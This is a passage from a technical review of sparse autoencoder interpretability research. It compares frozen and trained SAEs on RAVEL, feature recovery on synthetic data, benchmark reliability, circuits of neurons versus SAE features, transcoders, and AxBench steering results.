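Single runs at other sparsity levels in layer 12 gave similar results. The fully trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74 with 160 or more active latents, and the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62. The frozen encoder scored 0.63 with 160 active latents. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.78 with 320 active latents, but scores in layer 12 varied by 0.04 to 0.05 between runs, so this doesn't show that it is better than the fully trained SAE.

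Korznikov and colleagues conclude that causal editing scores alone can't distinguish learned features from random directions that happen to cover the space. Their results support this for the soft-frozen SAE but much less for the SAEs with a frozen decoder or a frozen encoder. In layer 12, the frozen decoder scored only slightly above 0.5, the score for a swap with no effect, while the frozen encoder's gain over 0.5 was well over half of the trained SAE's. Across both designs and all three layers, the trained SAE scored significantly higher than a fully frozen one in 20 of 24 comparisons, and than a soft-frozen one in none of six.

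The last two columns of the table are little help in judging any of these SAEs, because even the trained ones score close to 0.5. On Llama, a JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance in any of its three runs, and its latents predicted concepts no better than chance. It still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the trained JumpReLU SAE. A plausible reason for the scores near 0.5 is that by these layers the model has already moved information about the city to later tokens, as Chaudhary and Geiger found in GPT-2 small. Changing the city's own token would then be too late to affect the answer.

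### How much a soft-frozen SAE can learn

A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. That is a large angle in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly perpendicular and typically have a cosine of about 0.02. If a latent starts out nearly perpendicular to a model feature and turns 37 degrees towards it, their cosine rises from about 0 to about 0.6.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any of the 73,728 latents is at most about 10⁻³¹⁶, which is a good argument that no latent can line up exactly with the feature. But a latent with a cosine of 0.6 to the feature has still learned a lot about it, and the encoder can still learn everything it normally would. The soft-frozen SAE is therefore better described as restricted than as random.

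They also tried tighter limits, which allow less learning:

| Lowest cosine allowed | Largest turn | Explained variance | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0° | 0.43 | 0.56 |

(The last row uses directions drawn uniformly at random, as the soft-frozen SAEs do. The frozen decoder in the previous table drew its directions to match the statistics of real hidden vectors, which improved its reconstruction but not its RAVEL score.)

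Korznikov and colleagues describe the RAVEL scores at the three soft limits as largely stable, and given the noise, the drop from 0.73 to 0.68 could be chance. But when the frozen decoder is included in the comparison, the scores fall steadily as the decoder is allowed to learn less. We would expect this if the small learned adjustments account for most of the performance.

The soft-frozen SAE may instead match the ordinary trained one because the two are similar. Korznikov and colleagues trained a JumpReLU SAE without restrictions. After 5% of training, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. They suggest that SAEs get most of their performance from small adjustments to random directions, but don't claim to have confirmed this. If they are right, the trained SAE has found fewer of the model's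 own directions than its users assume.

### Why a mask can succeed with poor latents

RAVEL's mask only has to select a set of latents that, when swapped together, change a city's country and little else, so no single latent has to represent the country. Gemma's SAE has 32 latents for every dimension of the hidden vector, and training the mask on the labels selects the ones that help.

Suppose each direction in a soft-frozen SAE is at its limit. It can then be written as

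$$\mathbf{d}_i = 0.8\,\mathbf{r}_i + 0.6\,\boldsymbol{\ell}$$

where **r**ᵢ is the random starting direction and **ℓ** is the direction that changes the country. Any one of these latents is a poor match for **ℓ**, because most of its length is random. Now let the mask swap 25 such latents, each of which changes by one unit. The learned parts all point the same way and add up to 0.6 × 25 = 15. The random parts point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, leaving a length of only about 0.8 × √25 = 4. The combined change has a cosine of about 0.97 with **ℓ**. In this way, 25 mediocre latents can produce an almost perfect edit.

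With a frozen encoder, each latent fires when the hidden vector lies far enough along a random direction. Cities on the same continent probably have similar hidden vectors, so they tend to activate some of the same latents, and the decoder, which is still trained, can learn what those vectors have in common. About 30% of the latents in the frozen-encoder SAE had fairly accurate descriptions, scoring above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. A frozen decoder has neither advantage, since the mask can only pick latents whose random directions happen to point roughly the right way, which is consistent with its low score.

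A good RAVEL score is therefore evidence about a set of latents selected with labels, and much weaker evidence about any single latent in the set. Korznikov and colleagues consider the objection that SAEs may only be meant to learn useful groups of latents. They seem right to reply that researchers label, steer and intervene on latents one at a time, which makes sense only if the individual latents mean something.

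### Synthetic data with known features

With a real model, nobody can check a dictionary against the true list of features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial vectors with 100 dimensions, each the sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200 random directions. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so both settings matched the data. They then measured the cosine between each true feature and the latent closest to it. The best of 3,200 random latents would have a cosine of about 0.34 with a given true feature.

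When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because it allows exactly 20 active latents for every vector, which permits fewer other solutions. The other designs control the number only loosely or on average.

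In a more realistic version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 6% of vectors to about one vector in 300,000. Each of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

These percentages give rare and common features equal weight, which makes the result look worse than it is, at least for TopK. Because the frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the most common 43% of features account for almost 99% of all feature occurrences. If those are the ones TopK found, it missed very little of the data. The most common 8%, however, account for only about 55%. The other three designs therefore used combinations of other latents to reconstruct some of the data generated by features they had not found. So explained variance is a poor guide to whether an SAE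 has the right dictionary, whether or not features are weighted by frequency.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that real data would be even harder than their artificial data, because real features are correlated and theirs are independent. But their data is unusually hard in another way, because its features interfere with each other so much. If one measures an artificial vector along each of the 3,200 true directions, about 40 inactive features look at least as strong as a typical active one, and only 20 are active. An SAE's encoder does little more than take one such measurement per latent, so it would struggle even with the true directions. The same calculation for 160 active features out of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions gives only about five such inactive features.

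The training settings may matter too. On SynthSAEBench, a synthetic dataset with correlated and hierarchical features, Korznikov and colleagues again found that TopK did best. The average cosine between true features and their closest latents was 0.64 or 0.83 for TopK, depending on the number of active latents, and between 0.31 and 0.50 for the other designs. But Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs, including BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs, on the same dataset with its recommended settings and got average cosines of 0.56 to 0.79. He matched latents to features one to one and used a different dictionary size, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that these designs can recover features much better than the first experiment implies.

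TopK's success did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions were again competitive with the trained one. The failure on rare features seems more likely to carry over, because the training objective gives an SAE little benefit for using a latent on something that seldom occurs. The variables in causal tests, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, are rare in ordinary web text. This may partly explain why Makelov and colleagues got good control from SAEs trained only on sentences from the task, but not from SAEs trained on general text.

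### How reliable the intervention scores are

Chanin, who helped build *SAEBench*, audited six of its tests, including its version of RAVEL. He took a public SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and made two broken versions, one with the decoder's directions shuffled among the latents and one with random weights throughout. The original scored 0.70 on RAVEL, and both broken versions scored 0.29.

The RAVEL score can therefore detect a thoroughly broken SAE. But this is an easy test, because shuffling the decoder also ruins the reconstruction. The score of 0.29 is well below the 0.5 that a swap with no effect would get, which suggests that *SAEBench* runs the model on the SAE's reconstruction without adding the error back. A bad enough SAE would then stop the model from giving correct facts at all. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen SAEs are a harder test because their unfrozen parts could adapt over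 500 million training tokens.

Scores based on descriptions failed even the easy test. Shuffling the decoder left the interpretability score at 0.79, because that score depends only on when latents fire. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE, and found that SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights produced latents about as interpretable as those from a trained transformer. The conference version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, makes the claim for "many settings" across a wide range of Pythia models. Causal tests have an advantage over descriptions here, because a random transformer has learned nothing about cities and an SAE trained on one could not pass RAVEL.

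RAVEL scores are also very repeatable. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, and the overall score varied by only 0.2%. Its two components varied more, by 2.8% for changing the target and 2.5% for preserving the rest. The overall score is the average of the two, so it would have varied by almost 2% if they had varied independently. They must therefore move in opposite directions, with masks that change the target more often also disturbing other facts more often. A small difference in either component from a single run is weak evidence of a real difference.

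Retraining the SAE adds variation beyond that from repeating the test. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a RAVEL score of 0.717 for one type of SAE on the same layer of Gemma, with a standard deviation of 0.009 over five training runs. Those SAEs were trained on only 50 million tokens, but their score is close to the 0.72 of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs, which were trained on ten times as much text, and to the 0.70 and 0.71 of the two public SAEs that Chanin tested. Reasonable SAEs thus score within a few hundredths of each other.

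Chanin tested how well the RAVEL score separates similar SAEs by training four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. He split the variation in each of 34 scores into differences between variants, differences between training runs and fluctuations during a run. The variant clearly mattered for only seven scores, including RAVEL. The other six measure reconstruction or how well a few latents predict a concept, so RAVEL was the only one of the seven that involves an intervention. But the variant accounted for just 25% of the variation in RAVEL, and the ranking of the four variants agreed only weakly between sets of training runs, so a developer who trains each variant once could easily pick the wrong one.

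Larger differences in training do affect RAVEL scores. According to *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), SAEs trained end-to-end score notably lower on RAVEL, although the language model predicts text about equally well from their reconstructions. The two end-to-end SAEs that Chaudhary and Geiger tested on GPT-2 small also did badly. RAVEL evidently measures more than how well an SAE preserves the model's predictions.

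Two other intervention scores in *SAEBench* did much worse in the audit. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses classifiers that detect concepts, such as professions, from a hidden vector. It switches off the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks whether that classifier loses more accuracy than the others. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that relies partly on an unwanted cue, such as gender when it should detect a profession, and switches off the latents most associated with the cue. Both tests measure a classifier's output after changing latents, so they don't show what the language model would do.

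Chanin followed four SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training. With 50 or more latents switched off, SCR and TPP scores both fell during training for all four SAEs, as if training made them worse. With the usual setting of ten latents, SCR still fell for two of the four, while TPP rose slightly. On synthetic data with known features, TPP with ten latents had almost no correlation with how well an SAE recovered the features. SCR's correlation with recovery was 0.65 with ten latents and −0.64 with 500. Even with ten, a perfect artificial SAE had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against using either score.

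He could not test RAVEL against known features, because RAVEL measures how swapping features changes a language model's answers, and synthetic vectors don't come from a language model. So we know that the score is repeatable, improves during training and collapses for broken SAEs. We don't know whether the SAE with the most accurate features scores highest, and the soft-frozen results are a reason to doubt that it does.

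### Latents that never fire

A dictionary can also contain the right direction and still fail a causal test. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) gives examples from a toy model that stores 22 features in eight dimensions. Bal is an independent researcher and the experiment is small, but the mechanism is easy to verify.

A network sometimes stores two features as exactly opposite directions, as Elhage and colleagues' toy network did. An SAE may then learn one latent for the shared axis. Because of the ReLU, this latent fires for one feature and stays at zero for the other. Comparisons commonly ignore the sign of the cosine and so count both features as recovered. In Bal's better SAE, all 22 features passed a cosine threshold of 0.90, but for two of them, with cosines above 0.999, the matching latent never fired when the feature was present. In a deliberately poor SAE,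 the matching latent never fired for 3 of the 18 features that passed.

Bal's abstract puts the share of inert features among those passing the threshold much higher, at up to 77%. That figure comes from an earlier run in which the matching latent never fired for 17 of 22 features, but only one of those 17 matches had passed the threshold. A small check on GPT-2 small, using a cosine threshold of only 0.5, found one inert latent among seven matches.

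Swapping a silent latent has no effect, however well its direction fits, so the information must be in other latents or in the reconstruction error. But when Bal forced the silent latents to take negative values, which the encoder never produces, the missing features changed strongly and little else did. The SAE may therefore do worse than DAS partly because of its encoder, even where its decoder has a suitable direction. DAS reads and writes along the same directions and allows values of either sign.

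## Circuits: how many neurons or sparse features explain a behaviour

Circuit tests start from a behaviour, whereas the tests so far start from a variable that someone named in advance, such as a carry or a city's country. The researcher looks for a small set of internal units, called a circuit, that is enough to produce the behaviour, and prefers the kind of unit that needs the smaller circuit. This was the first causal test on which SAE features clearly beat neurons, with circuits about 15 times smaller in one model and 100 times smaller in another. A later study removed most of that lead by using different neurons.

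### How to score a circuit

The usual task is subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". The counterfactual input replaces "secretaries" with "secretary". The measure *m* is how strongly the model prefers the right verb form, calculated as the difference between the two forms' log-probabilities or logits.

To test a circuit *C*, the experimenter fixes every unit outside it at that unit's average value over the dataset, which is called mean ablation. The averages contain no information about the particular sentence. *Faithfulness* is the share of the model's preference that survives:

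$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *M* is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every unit is ablated. *Completeness* uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and leaves everything else running, so its ideal value is 0. Suppose the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated, 3 with only the circuit running and 1 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then 0.75 and completeness is 0.25, so part of the mechanism lies outside the circuit.

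There are far too many possible circuits to try them all. Researchers instead estimate how much *m* would change if a single unit *a* took its counterfactual value, and keep the units with the largest estimates. The cheapest estimate multiplies the change in the unit by a gradient:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_c - a_b)$$

One backward pass gives the gradients for all units at once. The estimate is wrong wherever *m* doesn't change linearly, so integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the two values. The size of a circuit therefore depends on the ranking as well as on the units, and a poor ranking makes the circuit look larger than it needs to be.

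### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, ran this test on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B with four sentence structures, some of which put a relative clause or a prepositional phrase between subject and verb. They used SAEs for the residual stream and for the outputs of every attention layer and MLP. Their "neurons" were the coordinates of the vectors that these SAEs decompose. They counted each feature or neuron separately at each token position.

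| Model | SAE nodes that explain most of the behaviour | Neurons that explain half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 500 | about 50,000 |

Completeness gave a similar picture. Ablating a few SAE nodes was enough to eliminate the models' performance, whereas it took hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. (The scores ignore the first third of each circuit, because early units respond to particular words and the test sentences use different ones.)

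Coordinates do badly here because a signal can be spread across many of them. Suppose Gemma represents the subject's number along a direction spread evenly over its 2,304 coordinates. Keeping half of the signal would then take 1,152 nodes at one position in one layer, while an SAE feature with that direction would keep all of it with one node.

Marks and colleagues also examined circuits for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause that were small enough to read, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Some features detect the subject's number and promote matching verb forms. Others detect the end of the clause, and the model uses them to move the number information there. The mechanism is plausible, but both circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21, so they account for about a fifth of the behaviour.

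### What the error nodes carry

The node counts are too favourable to SAEs. Marks and colleagues treat the part of a vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct as an extra node that the circuit can include. In Gemma, each of these error nodes holds 2,304 numbers that nobody can interpret, but counts as only one node.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that including error nodes makes the comparison with neurons unfair, so they repeated the test without them. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the models and lowered the best faithfulness a circuit of any size could reach. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the same problem in a Gemma-2-2B agreement circuit, where ablating the residual error nodes completely destroyed performance.

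In the 2024 version of their paper, Marks and colleagues put the errors of their Pythia SAEs at 1% to 15% of the variance. These errors can compound because information in the residual stream has to pass through an SAE at every layer. If each of Gemma's 26 layers lost 5% of a signal and nothing restored it, only about a quarter would be left at the end. The features alone are therefore a much less complete explanation than the headline counts suggest.

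### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether the circuits are useful. They trained classifiers on top of both models to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. Because gender and profession are perfectly correlated in this data, a classifier trained on it can succeed by detecting gender.

Their method, SHIFT, finds the circuit behind the classifier's decisions. A person then reads what each feature responds to and switches off those that seem irrelevant to the profession. An optional last step is to retrain the classifier on the same biased data. They switched off 55 of 67 features in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma. For comparison, they used gender labels to pick the same number of features or neurons automatically. The test set has equal numbers of men and women in each profession, so a gender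 accuracy of 50% means the classifier ignores gender. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy on profession among the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Method | Pythia: profession (%) | Pythia: gender (%) | Pythia: worst group (%) | Gemma: profession (%) | Gemma: gender (%) | Gemma: worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
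| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Features picked with labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Neurons picked with labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT does about as well as training on balanced data. Switching off random SAE features had almost no effect, so the choice of features matters. These results are good evidence that some SAE features capture gender well enough to remove it. They are stronger evidence than the automated spurious-cue scores that Chanin found unreliable, because they measure a classifier's accuracy on labelled people.

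The comparison with neurons is weaker, even though Marks and colleagues say the neurons had an unfair advantage because they were chosen using labels. Gemma has about 180,000 of these coordinates at each token position, so removing 43 will not eliminate a signal spread over thousands. Marks and colleagues explain the failure differently, saying that the neurons most involved in detecting gender also help detect profession. Testing more neurons, or neurons inside the MLPs, would help separate these explanations.

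### Circuits of MLP neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford repeated the agreement test with different neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). Marks and colleagues had used coordinates of the MLP output, whereas Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP, which are neurons in the strict sense. In Llama-3.1 8B, the model they mainly used, each MLP turns a vector of 4,096 numbers into 14,336 of these activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to get an output of 4,096 numbers.

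The output is a sum with one term per neuron,

$$\mathbf{o} = \sum_{k} h_k\,\mathbf{w}_k$$

where *h*ₖ is the neuron's activation and **w**ₖ is the fixed direction that it adds. A single active neuron thus generally changes nearly all 4,096 output coordinates, and it may take thousands of coordinates to do the work of one neuron. The output coordinates also lack the incentive that the non-linearity gives a model to align its features with MLP neurons.

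With integrated gradients as the ranking method, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Ranking with RelP instead closed the gap with SAE features, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This is a tiny fraction of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons that Llama-3.1 8B has at each token position.

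The figure of 200 isn't comparable with the 50,000 neurons in Gemma, because Marks and colleagues also ablated attention outputs and the residual stream, whereas ablating MLP neurons leaves attention running normally. The neuron count should instead be compared with results from SAEs for MLP outputs in the same model, which also leave attention alone. Arora and colleagues let the SAE circuits include error nodes, so the method did not favour neurons.

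Results for Gemma-2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) are slightly weaker. In the 2-billion-parameter model, neuron circuits are again about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, but Arora and colleagues describe them as competitive with SAEs or approaching them. Wider SAEs made little difference. All of these results come from one grammatical task, with 40 held-out pairs for each sentence structure, and use SAEs from public collections made in 2024.

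### Was it the units or the ranking?

RelP uses the same product of a gradient and a change in value, but it takes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model. For each input, it treats the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and part of the MLP's non-linearity as constants. What remains in an MLP neuron is a product of two linear functions of the input:

$$h = s\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x})(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

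where *s* is the frozen part. Multiplying the gradient of *h* by **x** gives 2*h*, because **x** appears twice, so every path through an MLP would count double. RelP therefore halves the gradient at this step, and the attributions then add up properly from layer to layer. It needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in these experiments. The simplified copy only ranks the neurons, and the final test runs on the original model.

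The early advantage of SAEs came mostly from comparing their features with the wrong neurons. Arora and colleagues got the hundredfold reduction in circuit size with integrated gradients, the same ranking method that Marks and colleagues used. A better ranking method closed only the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features. In a variant where the ranking method was given only the original sentences, without counterfactuals, MLP neurons ranked by integrated gradients already needed considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives.

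It is less clear that RelP itself is better than other gradient methods. On the part of *MIB* that tests circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs, RelP and the plain gradient estimate both had an average error of 0.08 in Llama-3.1, while two versions of integrated gradients had 0.10 and 0.16. For individual neurons, Arora and colleagues compare RelP only with integrated gradients. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* avoids gradient rankings by training a binary mask over SAE features, including for subject-verb agreement. Training such masks for MLP neurons too would be a good way to check how much the ranking matters.

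For the residual stream, there may still be a real advantage for SAEs, because it has no better set of neurons to switch to.

### Small circuits of neurons can be hard to read

A circuit with 200 neurons explains little if nobody can say what the neurons do. Arora and colleagues looked at the neurons in a larger circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". Many have an obvious connection to grammar. One responds to plural nouns in several languages. Another has positive values on the English pronoun "it" and negative values on various Russian nouns and pronouns, so it makes sense only with a separate label for each sign. But the automatic descriptions of others refer to chemical production or the newspaper word "Times". Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

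The connections are a further problem. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, it took roughly 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

They had more success with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct that were important for this question, and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, in six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state. Anthropic researchers had earlier found similar groups in another model using cross-layer transcoders, which are learned replacements for a model's MLPs.

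Scaling the activation of one neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions. This is a surprisingly large effect for a single neuron, and it suggests that neurons are not always too entangled to be useful.

Scaling groups of neurons is still a weaker test than an interchange intervention. The experimenters chose the strength for each group from a range of −4 to 4 times its normal value, and any other state's capital would have fitted their hypothesis about the Texas neurons. In an interchange intervention, they would copy in values from a question about, say, Oakland, and the model would have to answer "Sacramento".

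### Transcoders

Much of the work on circuits now uses transcoders instead of SAEs. In *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) train a wide, sparsely active network to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. An SAE trained on the MLP's output describes only that output, so tracing its features back to the input still requires going through the original MLP, where the connections vary from one input to the next. A transcoder's features have fixed input and output weights, so researchers can study how a feature in one layer affects features in later layers for inputs in general.

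Transcoders don't seem to be less accurate than SAEs. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained both with identical designs on an image-generation model, and at a given sparsity the transcoders were as good or modestly better in all six settings. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a model built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's vectors were on average about 53% closer to the true ones than the SAE's, measured by cosine similarity. Neurons may therefore do less well against transcoders than against SAEs for MLP outputs.

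*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) finds that transcoder features overlap with the neurons of sparsified MLPs. It examines 13 public transcoders and counts a feature as a "neuron feature" if its input and output weights both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single neuron in a sparsified version of the MLP. In late layers, neuron features make up more than half of all feature activations. They recur across training runs and account for most of the transcoders' faithfulness to the original model.

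A cosine of 0.7 is a loose match, since about half of each vector's squared length can still differ. But it is far above what chance would produce in thousands of dimensions, and the transcoder wasn't trained to copy neurons. So a method designed to replace neurons often relearns them. That supports Arora and colleagues, at least for late layers. It is still unclear what the remaining features are, and the paper calls for better ways to attribute the structure that doesn't match neurons.

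### Why circuits and swaps can disagree

In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, SAE features did no better than neurons, even though most of those neurons were residual-stream coordinates, the kind that did so badly in circuits. This is largely because the benchmark's learned masks have no penalty for size. If a variable is spread over 2,000 coordinates, the mask can select all of them, whereas in a circuit each one would add to the count. The SAE's main advantage, that it can do more with fewer units, therefore has no effect on the benchmark's score.

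The two kinds of test also treat mixed units differently. In the earlier example with two variables, *X* and *Y*, stored at an angle to two neurons, no mask over the neurons or over the SAE's three latents could always change *X* and keep *Y*. Now suppose the behaviour depends only on *X*. Keeping both neurons gives the perfect scores of 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, and so does keeping the latents "*X* only" and "both". The units in a circuit keep their natural values, so containing *Y* as well does no harm. Agreement is an especially easy case, because only one variable, the subject's number, changes between the two inputs.

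Reconstruction error also affects this comparison. A circuit can include error nodes and use any information they contain, whereas the benchmark's swaps leave the error at its base value.

The good results for MLP neurons don't contradict the benchmark's results for neurons, because the two sets of results concern different units. The MLP results also don't show that an MLP neuron would pass an interchange intervention. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post about models trained to have mostly zero weights, argues more generally that looking only for smaller circuits with good task performance can produce misleading explanations, and presents evidence that one pruning method did so.

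An advantage of circuits is that finding them requires no hypothesis about variables. Marks and colleagues found thousands of behaviours by clustering text according to how Pythia-70M processes it, then automatically computed a circuit for each. They leave evaluating these circuits as an open problem. One cluster was about continuing numbered lists, and its circuit combined general features for "the next item" with narrower features that copy the number that followed an earlier occurrence of the same word. To find this with an interchange intervention, someone would first have had to guess that there were two mechanisms.

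## Steering: sparse features against supervised directions

In steering, an experimenter strengthens a feature while the model writes, then checks whether the text changes as intended. When Templeton and colleagues amplified their Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, Claude began to bring up the bridge. The usual intervention adds the same direction to the hidden vector at every token:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{w}$$

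Here **w** is the feature's direction and α is the steering strength. For an SAE feature, **w** comes from the decoder, while supervised methods learn **w** from labelled texts.

Steering is a causal test, but it differs from an interchange intervention, which copies in a value that the model computed on another input. In steering, the experimenter picks α, which can be far above any value the feature takes naturally, so the model may end up in states it never reaches on ordinary text. Steering also has a looser criterion for success, since any sensible text about the bridge counts, whereas an interchange intervention has only one correct output.

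Steering is in one respect a harder test of SAEs than swapping latents with a learned mask. A mask can swap hundreds of latents together, but steering usually relies on a single latent, so it tests more directly whether individual latents match their labels.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and two in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. Every concept was the published description of a feature in a Gemma Scope SAE, so the SAE always had a supposedly matching feature. For each concept, the supervised methods were trained on 72 responses that contained it, written by another language model, and 72 of Gemma's ordinary responses as counterexamples.

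The steered model then answers ordinary instructions, and a language model judges each answer. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, but one with 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. Steering that has no effect should therefore score about 0, because the concept will rarely appear by chance. This makes the scale easier to read than RAVEL's, where doing nothing scores 50%. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and tested that strength on five others.

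The simplest supervised method, difference of means, takes the average hidden vector of the responses with the concept and subtracts the average for the counterexamples. A linear probe learns the direction that best separates the two sets. Neither method tests how the direction changes the model's output.

Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, trains one direction to detect the concept and to produce it. The detection score at token *j* is *a*ⱼ = ReLU(**h**ⱼ · **w**), and during training the intervention is

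$$\mathbf{h}_i' = \mathbf{h}_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} a_j\Big)\,\mathbf{w}$$

The strength of the push is the average of the *k* highest detection scores in the text. Training adjusts **w** so that the steered model gives high probability to responses that contain the concept, and it penalizes detection scores outside the top *k*. Like DAS, ReFT-r1 learns from the effect of its own intervention.

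The table also includes prompting, in which a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and two fine-tuning methods. LoRA trains small changes to the weights, and LoReFT trains an edit to the hidden vectors. "Detection" is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Detection, average | Steering: 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Steering, average |
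|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| LoRA | – | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Difference of means | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
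| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The SAE features did very badly in absolute terms. Their average score was 0.165 before rounding, and the lowest possible score above zero is 1, so at most one in six of their texts scored above zero. Prompting did best, but a prompt isn't part of the model's internal state, so its success doesn't show which internal units are best. AxBench also has no results for neurons.

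ReFT-r1 is the more relevant comparison for SAE features, since both steer with a single direction. ReFT-r1 scored about three times as high. Difference of means had a much smaller lead over SAE features. It beat the SAE feature on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half a win, and on only 52% at layer 31 of the larger model.

Labels alone don't explain ReFT-r1's success, because the linear probe also used labels and steered worse than the SAE features. The probe was excellent at detecting concepts but nearly useless for producing them. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues used the training data to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept, detection rose from 0.70 to 0.92 but steering got slightly worse.

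Wu and colleagues trained one steering vector only to make the desired responses more likely, and it had the lowest score of all, 0.03, so training on the output is not enough either. The low score may be partly because this was the only learned direction whose length they did not fix.

Poor labels probably lowered the SAEs' scores as well. The labels come from an automatic procedure that, according to Wu and colleagues, favours concepts tied to particular tokens and misses more abstract ones. A feature that steers well towards a concept its label doesn't describe would get a low score.

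### Features that detect and features that produce

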